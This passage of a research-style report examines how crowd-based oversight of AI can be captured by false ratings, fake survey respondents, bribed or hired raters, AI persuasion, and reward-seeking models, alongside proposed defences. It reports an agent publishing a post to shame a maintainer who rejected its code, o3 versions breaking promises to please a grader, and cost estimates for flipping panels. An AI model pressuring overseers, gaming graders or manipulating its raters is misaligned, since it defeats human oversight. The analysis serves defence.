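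The proof requires that a model's features can vary independently, so that a developer could make an accurate model with or without British spelling. Under that condition, the limit on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks as the number of comparisons per rater, *n*, grows, halving each time *n* quadruples.

The method gives up some accuracy in return. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the group's loss compared with the best possible model is at most about

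$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of features. The left-hand term reflects the gap between the median and the average, and it shrinks as raters join. The other term reflects errors in estimating each person's preferences, and it grows with the number of raters. To double the number of raters without increasing that term, a developer would need four times as many comparisons from each of them, or eight times as many in total. This is an upper limit, so the real loss could be much smaller.

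A median can also fail to reflect the preferences of a large minority. If 400 of 1,001 raters care strongly about access for people with disabilities and the rest don't mind either way, the median weight on access is zero. The limit on the loss holds only when the median of raters' preferences is close to the average.

The guarantee also covers only one rater lying alone. If 501 of the 1,001 colluded, they would control every median. The paper consists of proofs, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on a large language model.

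### How many false ratings it takes

An attacker may want to damage a model or be working for somebody else, rather than trying to get a model they personally like. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their work from that of researchers studying this problem, who assume that an attacker has corrupted some fraction of the ratings and look for training methods that still work. In some of these studies the attacker can only reverse raters' choices, while in another the attacker can also alter the material being rated.

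Suppose 60% of honest ratings prefer a cautious answer to a risky one, and a share *ε* of all ratings is false and always favors the risky answer. The cautious answer then gets 0.6(1 − *ε*) of all ratings and loses its majority once *ε* passes one sixth, or about 17%. If honest raters prefer it by only 52% to 48%, less than 4% false ratings is enough. Smaller shares still weaken the measured preference, and 10% false ratings would cut it from 60% to 54%.

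An attacker who cares about one subject needs far fewer false ratings. Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, of which 1,000 are about medical advice, and honest raters again favor caution by 60% to 40%. Adding 201 false ratings would reverse the majority on medical advice while making up only 0.2% of the data. If ten raters supplied those 1,000 comparisons in equal numbers, an attacker could get the same result by bribing two of them. The amount an attacker must spend therefore depends more on the number of raters than on the number of ratings.

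This arithmetic treats each subject separately, but a reward model learns from all of them at once. Honest ratings of legal or financial advice might partly correct what the model wrongly learned about medicine, or the error might spread to law and finance.

If a developer trained its model on ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, an attacker could open accounts and click instead of bribing a paid rater or getting hired as one. The attacker could also concentrate the false feedback on one subject by choosing the prompts, as in the Arena attack that used questions in Hungarian. Giving each account little weight would help only if accounts were hard to obtain.

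### AI answers in online surveys

Public-input exercises and many rating tasks depend on people whom companies recruit and pay online, and those people can get AI to do the work. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) cites a 2024 survey on Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, in which 34.3% said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports the team's own small trial on Prolific, in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Copying isn't proof of AI use, and the paper offers the figure only as an illustration.

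Westwood built an AI agent that completes whole surveys. It gives itself an age, income, education and home state, remembers its earlier answers, and types one key at a time with occasional mistakes. It failed ten of 6,000 attempts at questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents. It also hid its abilities by nearly always declining tasks that most people can't do, such as writing a program in an old computer language.

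A single added instruction made the agent favor one political party while still reporting its assigned party membership accurately. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents would have been enough to change the leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 people and were nearly tied, so an attacker would need many more fake respondents to overturn a clear majority. But in a public-input exercise, developers may most want the public to settle the close questions.

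Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that getting into a survey is harder than passing one, because a good survey company checks people's identities and devices and tracks their behavior across studies. Westwood hadn't tested whether an agent could maintain an account under those conditions. One of the critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is sound, and Westwood notes that an attacker would need accounts and would have to be selected for studies.

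### Looking for AI respondents

The best evidence on how often AI agents answer online surveys comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave the same survey to AI agents, to 211 people they watched in person, and to participants from seven online services. They kept the five tests that most people passed and many agents failed. The most effective test checked typing for signs such as an unnaturally even rhythm or too few keystrokes.

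| Source | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Amazon's Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

Some who failed were probably people who looked up answers or pasted text, so these figures aren't direct counts of AI agents. With about 200 participants, Prolific's rate wasn't clearly different from the in-person rate.

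The survey also asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed the tests rated it much more ethical than those who passed. Including them raised the Mechanical Turk average from 1.22 to 2.33, compared with about 0.86 among people tested in person. A developer that used such a sample to write rules for AI could have mistaken the views of people who cheated for public opinion.

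One agent passed every test it attempted, but its designer knew all the tests in advance and could practice against them. The agent skipped the one test that would have meant breaking web browsers' terms of use. Each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1, which Zhang and colleagues consider too expensive for someone who wants to earn money from surveys. It would be cheap for someone who wants to change the result. An attacker would spend $324 on 52 responses and get $52 back in fees. Getting 52 accounts past identity checks would probably cost more.

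Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports much lower figures from a study that Prolific funded. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were so poor that the researchers suspected old-fashioned scripts rather than AI. Westwood objected that outsiders couldn't verify the results because Prolific hadn't let them examine its detection tool.

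### What survey companies changed

In May 2025, Prolific introduced a check to detect people who use AI to write answers, based on behavior such as pasting and switching between browser tabs. In February 2026 it added another to detect AI agents that complete entire surveys. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, reports a test in which each agent took the survey 25 times. The new check caught all the agents and passed every human. Ordinary attention checks distinguished poorly between agents and humans, with agents passing 68% of them and humans 86%.

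Prolific says it also requires new participants to show an identity document and record a live video selfie. It asks for new selfies at unannounced times, according to its *Methodological justification pack*. In *Introducing authenticity checks beta*, the company says its check for AI agents has flagged 0.04% of more than a million submissions, and it offers researchers double their money back for any agent they find.

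These are a company's claims about its own product, but independent figures from Zhang and colleagues fit them reasonably well. The researchers also examined how services with low failure rates enroll people, and concluded that the procedures seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. Nobody has compared the same service before and after the changes, so it isn't clear how much the new checks contributed. Mechanical Turk, which had the worst results, stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

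Checking for AI doesn't stop someone from hiring people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a worldwide trade in filling out surveys. People share ways to get into surveys on social networks, and Facebook posts offer Mechanical Turk accounts for sale. Many apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English. A real participant who has taken a bribe can pass all of Prolific's checks, as well as World's face checks.

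### Open calls and invited samples

An organizer can let anyone take part or choose whom to invite. Anthropic and OpenAI both invited people for the exercises described above, but in 2024 OpenAI also asked the public to comment on the first Model Spec. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* reports that OpenAI didn't say whether or how it would use the comments.

Inviting people at random mainly protects against organized campaigns. Suppose 10,000 Americans want to weaken a safety rule. All of them can answer an open call, but if the organizer instead draws 1,000 names at random from about 260 million adults, the chance that any of them is chosen is about 4%. Fake accounts don't help the campaign either, as with a panel drawn from an electoral roll.

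Anthropic's sample matched the population on several traits, but it was recruited through a survey company rather than drawn at random from the population. An attacker can sign up with such companies and wait to be selected. An attacker who controlled 1% of the available accounts could expect about ten places in a sample of 1,000, enough to block a popular statement in the Polis example. Westwood expects services that anyone can join to be the most vulnerable, and samples drawn from a list of home addresses to be probably immune to fake respondents.

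Neither approach prevents bribery, but a random draw stops the attacker from signing up willing people in advance. The organizer can make bribery harder still by keeping the members' names secret until they have voted.

Invited samples also leave almost everyone out. The screening questions in Anthropic's exercise excluded people who knew little about AI, and OpenAI's excluded people who couldn't read English, although models affect both groups. Even a random sample will usually miss rare problems. If a model harms one person in 5,000, a sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of including nobody who was harmed. An open call gives people who were harmed a way to come forward, and it is harder for a company to dismiss than a group the company picked itself.

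An organizer could let anyone submit evidence or propose a rule, but let only a random sample vote. X does something similar when it checks a note's score against ratings it has requested. A campaign could still flood the organizer with proposals, so someone would have to sort them. In Anthropic's exercise, which had only 1,002 participants, moderators had to remove 852 statements.

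## What changes when the attacker is an AI system

The attacks described so far mostly need people to open the accounts, find members who will take a bribe and make sure everyone does what they agreed to do. AI systems can now do some of this work. The attacker could be a person or company using AI as a tool, an AI agent pursuing a goal that somebody gave it, or the model that the oversight body is judging. There is much more evidence about some of these cases than others.

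The best-documented attackers are people using AI tools. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 paid tasks on RentAHuman, a site built for AI agents to hire people. They found people using the site for fraud, some of them through its automated interface. They found only suggestive evidence of agents posting tasks their owners hadn't approved, and no evidence of outsiders hijacking an agent. Activity that looks like the work of independent AI agents may also have a person behind it. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traced four extremely active commenters to one human operator.

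A few agents seem to have gone further than their owners intended. In February 2026 an agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular charting library, and the volunteer Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison 2026). In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls this an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a catalogue of incidents, attributes the post to the agent's own misalignment rather than to malicious instructions, though this is hard to confirm because the owner is anonymous. Shambaugh was in effect the only overseer, and the agent put pressure on him without bribery or vote-rigging.

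There appears to be no public case of a model gaining control of the crowd that judges it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that a misaligned model could use persuasion to influence its human auditors, but they didn't test this. A model that tried this would have an advantage over outside attackers, who must first find the raters, because the raters already read the model's answers.

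### Cheaper false identities

The cost of capture consists of fake accounts, rented votes, bribes and the expected punishment. AI probably lowers the cost of fake accounts the most.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI-run personas that keep a stable identity and memory, work toward a shared goal in different voices, and adapt to how people respond, all with little human supervision. Older operations needed staff to run their fake accounts, as Russia's Internet Research Agency did on Twitter in 2016. Just 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to remove some of the limits on cost and speed. One of their main worries is that personas planted in opposing communities could create a false consensus that seems to bridge political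 divides, which is the kind of agreement Community Notes rewards.

In the earlier estimate for Community Notes, using ten accounts to fake agreement on a note cost roughly $80, with about $50 for the labor of building rating histories and $30 for phone plans. If AI did that labor almost for free, the total would fall to little more than $30.

Account suspensions can add much more to an attacker's costs than labor does. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) found 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts active in Japanese-language X, which had already suspended 96.8% of them. If X suspended fake note raters at the same rate, an attacker would need about 31 accounts for each one that survived, and the phone plans for ten survivors would cost about $930 instead of $30. If half the accounts survived, the plans would cost only $60. AI would therefore help an attacker more by keeping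 accounts from being suspended than by saving labor.

The accounts in that study mostly used simple automation, and only 0.038% of their posts made political claims. This is some evidence that sophisticated AI swarms have not yet taken over, but a search for coordinated behavior is also more likely to find crude accounts than subtle ones. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at Africa, also describes the full capabilities of swarms as still emerging.

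Fake accounts are already common where crowds rate AI agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied a public registry where users leave scores for agents, and grouped reviewers whose first funds came from the same source. It flagged 59% of reviewers as Sybils on one blockchain, 74% on another and 91% on a third. Without their feedback, many agents had no usable ratings. A shared source of funds doesn't prove a shared owner, but the problem would be serious even if many of the flags were wrong. None of this required advanced AI, because anyone with a blockchain account could leave a review.

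A similar figure from a social network for AI agents is less convincing. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) classified 66% of 174,458 agents as coordinated puppets. Most of the flags came from posting too fast or repeating similar text, which a badly designed agent could do alone. The test that looked for more than ten agents posting to the same thread within five seconds flagged only 27.

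### Agents that hire people

AI barely changes the price of rented votes, since LobbyFi can charge a program as much as it charges a person. But an AI agent can control a blockchain account without showing identification, so it could buy votes on LobbyFi by itself.

Paying people is harder to automate, though agents have started doing it. The company Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit from a shop in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but also made scheduling mistakes and placed large unnecessary orders. Semafor reports that an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer after noticing that supplies were low. Both agents were doing ordinary work for their owners, not bribing anyone, but an agent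 that can hire staff has most of the practical skills it would need to recruit voters.

RentAHuman also makes it easier to find willing people. Mehta and Deshkumar counted 50,953 applications for the 303 tasks, with a median of 29 per task. Five listings for manipulating social media offered a median of $1 per worker, and the largest was open to up to 500 people. At that price, 501 votes in an online ranking would cost about $500. Votes on whether a model is safe might cost more, because people may feel worse about selling them.

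Markets in votes usually fail partly because the seller can't be sure of getting paid. RentAHuman holds payments in escrow, meaning a third party keeps the money until the worker finishes. Buyers there also often ask for proof. In a later sample of 779 listings, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* found that buyers asked for a screenshot in 20% and proof of identity in 31%. A screenshot of a completed ballot would be a receipt proving how the worker voted, unless the worker could change the vote afterwards.

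These listings show what buyers asked for but not whether they got it. One of the researchers applied for a harmless task on RentAHuman, completed it and sent proof, but the buyer never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 showed no workers hired. It is also unclear how much of the hiring comes from AI. About a third of the tasks in the first sample arrived through automated channels, but people can use those channels too. In the later sample, only 72 listings, from 20 display names, named an agent or bot as the buyer.

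Simple screening could stop some of this. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules that flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after labeling the same tasks, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones.

### Punishment and other costs that remain

AI can make an attacker harder to catch by reducing the number of accomplices. A briber who approaches hundreds of people runs a high risk that one of them will inform. An attacker who uses AI to run 501 accounts has no accomplices who could inform. People hired by an AI agent could still report the offer, but they might not know who made it. For example, RentAHuman labeled 300 of the 303 tasks as coming from a human, including every task from an automated channel.

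The law still applies to whoever is behind the agent. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna's employees legally work for Andon Labs. An AI developer that used agents to bribe a panel would face the same fines as one that used its own staff, provided investigators could connect the agents to the company. Fines are a much weaker threat to an owner who stays anonymous, as the matplotlib agent's owner did even after coming forward.

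AI also can't give one person a second genuine passport or attend a meeting in person. An attacker would have to hire someone to do that. Four RentAHuman listings sought someone to stand in for another person, at a median of $60 an hour. At that rate, sending 501 stand-ins to an eight-hour meeting would cost about $240,000, not counting forged documents. If the organizers had drawn the panel from an electoral roll, the attacker would also have to get the stand-ins past officials who were expecting other people.

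### Persuasion without bribes

The cost formula covers votes that an attacker fakes or pays for. An attacker can also persuade honest members to vote differently, and large experiments now show how well AI persuades people.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could change the views of 76,977 British adults on political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Models told to be as persuasive as they could moved people 8.3 points compared with a control group, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points. Tailoring the arguments to each person added only about 0.4 points. An attacker therefore wouldn't need private information about panel members to persuade them.

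The 2026 experiments compared AI with skilled people, who could win cash prizes:

| Human persuaders | AI's advantage in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

No individual human persuader did better than the AI average. In a separate test with real money, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

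AI's advantage came mainly from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the human debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI's messages to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. An oversight body could similarly limit how much each side submits.

People were also bad at noticing false claims. Participants were about as likely to think their partner had lied whether a large or small share of the partner's claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A panel might therefore reach the wrong verdict even if every member were honest and independent.

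The experiments suggest that reaching the members may be harder than persuading them. Suppose 601 members of a panel of 1,001 oppose releasing a model, so 101 need to change their minds for a majority to support it. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people. Even the lowest of these rates would flip the panel. But human canvassers would need about 140 hours to hold 601 conversations of 14 minutes each, which would cost nearly £20,000 at the £140 an hour paid in the study. AI could hold all the conversations at once for very little money.

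This calculation favors the attacker. Some people would have changed their answers anyway, nobody argued the other side, and the participants had agreed to take part in a conversation. Panel members who had studied the evidence might be harder to persuade. AI's effect had also dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, but this fading would come too late to protect a panel that votes the same day.

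Many personas could also persuade people by making a view look popular. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports a simulation in which adding 80 AI agents with opposing views raised the share against by 12.5% in a debate on abortion and by 33.2% in one on capitalism. The simulated public was made of AI models, so the result shows that the idea is plausible but not how real people would react.

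### Learning to please the judges

A model can influence its judges without talking to them. If its training rewards answers that get approval, it can learn to predict which answers the judge will approve and give those, even when users or developers want something else. This is called reward-seeking, and it is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model acts the same as a well-behaved one whenever the judge rewards good behavior.

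Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that its automated grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task where it had to break a promise to finish. This is how often they broke it:

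| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the later version believed the grader valued honesty, it kept its promise nearly every time, so someone who tested it only under that condition would have concluded it was honest. In a separate test, training another model to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 points to 86.

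These results are strong evidence that training can make a model more likely to base its actions on what its grader will reward, at least on some tasks. But the grader was software, so they don't show a model manipulating a crowd, and the models had not had the safety training that normally comes before release. If a developer trains a model on human ratings, though, the raters become part of the grader, and a reward-seeking model could behave well in everything they see and badly elsewhere. This would require no bribery, and adding raters wouldn't help if they all saw the same good behavior.

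Training on approval might also make wrong answers more convincing. The 2025 persuasion experiments offer some related evidence. The researchers trained software on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. A model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of the much larger GPT-4o.

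So models can get better at changing people's judgments when developers select for it, though they become somewhat less accurate. But the participants gave opinions on political issues rather than checking answers for mistakes, and the software selected replies for persuasiveness, not for how much raters liked them. The experiment makes it more plausible that ordinary training on ratings could teach a model to mislead its raters, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

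### AI helpers and AI voters

An oversight body may also want to use AI itself. Members could use it to summarize long test reports, or let an agent vote for them on routine cases. Schroeder and colleagues point out that openly used AI tools could help people who lack the time or don't speak the language well to take part. The volunteers who rate Community Notes already deal with many AI-written notes, and a panel judging hundreds of models a year would have trouble reading everything without help.

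Many jurors may use the same AI model and inherit its mistakes, which could make the majority less reliable. If 31 jurors are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 99% of the time. If all 31 instead follow copies of one model that is right 70% of the time, and the copies always agree, the majority is also right only 70% of the time.

If 100 members of an otherwise evenly divided panel of 1,001 let the same AI assistant decide for them, they form a bloc large enough to win almost every vote, even if they have never spoken to each other. An attacker who would otherwise have to bribe 100 people could instead write one deceptive document that misleads the assistant. The company that makes the assistant would have the same power over the vote, which would be a particular problem if the panel were judging one of the company's own models.

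AI members of a group may also influence its human members. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and agents into groups that had to agree on a description of an abstract shape. Over 40 rounds, members were paired at random and saw each other's descriptions. When agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 61% of the words in the final descriptions. People moved toward the agents' wording more than the agents moved toward theirs. The agents all ran the same model, and their descriptions started out much more alike than the people's and changed less over time.

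This game had no right answer, and members saw a score for how well their descriptions matched, so it resembles a Schelling game more than a jury weighing evidence. In systems that pay for agreement, such as UMA and Kleros, a popular AI model's answer could become the one that everyone expects everyone else to choose, which would give even people who thought the model was wrong a reason to follow it.

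Using several different models should help, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Models from different companies may make the same mistakes because they can learn from much of the same data. Before relying on the models, the organizers could test them on old cases with known answers and count how often they are wrong on the same cases.

### Anti-collusion rules for AI agents

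If agents sit on a panel, they might also collude. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, consider how five kinds of rules against human cartels would work on groups of agents:

| Measure | Version for AI agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Lower scores, loss of tools, exclusion | An owner can copy or slightly change a banned agent and enter it again |
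| Leniency for informers | A reward for the first agent to report | An agent may have no concept that it is colluding, and its reports are hard to verify |
| Audits | Logs of messages and actions, random checks | Similar models behave alike without coordinating |
| Market design | Agents choose without seeing others' choices, and use different models | Limits on communication also prevent useful cooperation |
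| Governance | Independent overseers, gradual rollout, a way to shut agents down | There may be too many decisions for people to review |

The paper is mostly conceptual and doesn't test these measures together, but it cites some experiments. In one, a simulation of pricing software, collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty for high prices increased. That result applies when whoever sets the rules also controls how the agents learn. A panel that lets members bring their own agents doesn't control how those agents learn.

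Leniency for colluders who confess is probably the defense that carries over worst to AI agents. It worked against a cartel of European truck makers because the companies had a lot to lose. MAN confessed and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the others paid €2.93 billion between them. An agent that its owner can erase and restart has no such reason to confess. Agents might also take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect the rewards, like the friends who stage a cartel to split an informer's payment.

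AI agents are easier to audit than human groups in one respect, because organizers can record everything the agents write to each other and rerun a case without the messages. If the agents still agree, communication wasn't the cause. Rules against collusion are limited because copies of one model can agree on a wrong answer without exchanging messages, and hiding their votes from each other doesn't prevent this. Of the measures in the table, only using different models addresses this problem directly.

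Penalties would work better if they fell on the agent's owner, who can't start again as easily as an agent can. For instance, each owner could put up a deposit and lose it if any of their agents colluded. The organizers would then have to know which agents belonged to the same person, because otherwise an owner could enter many agents under different names.
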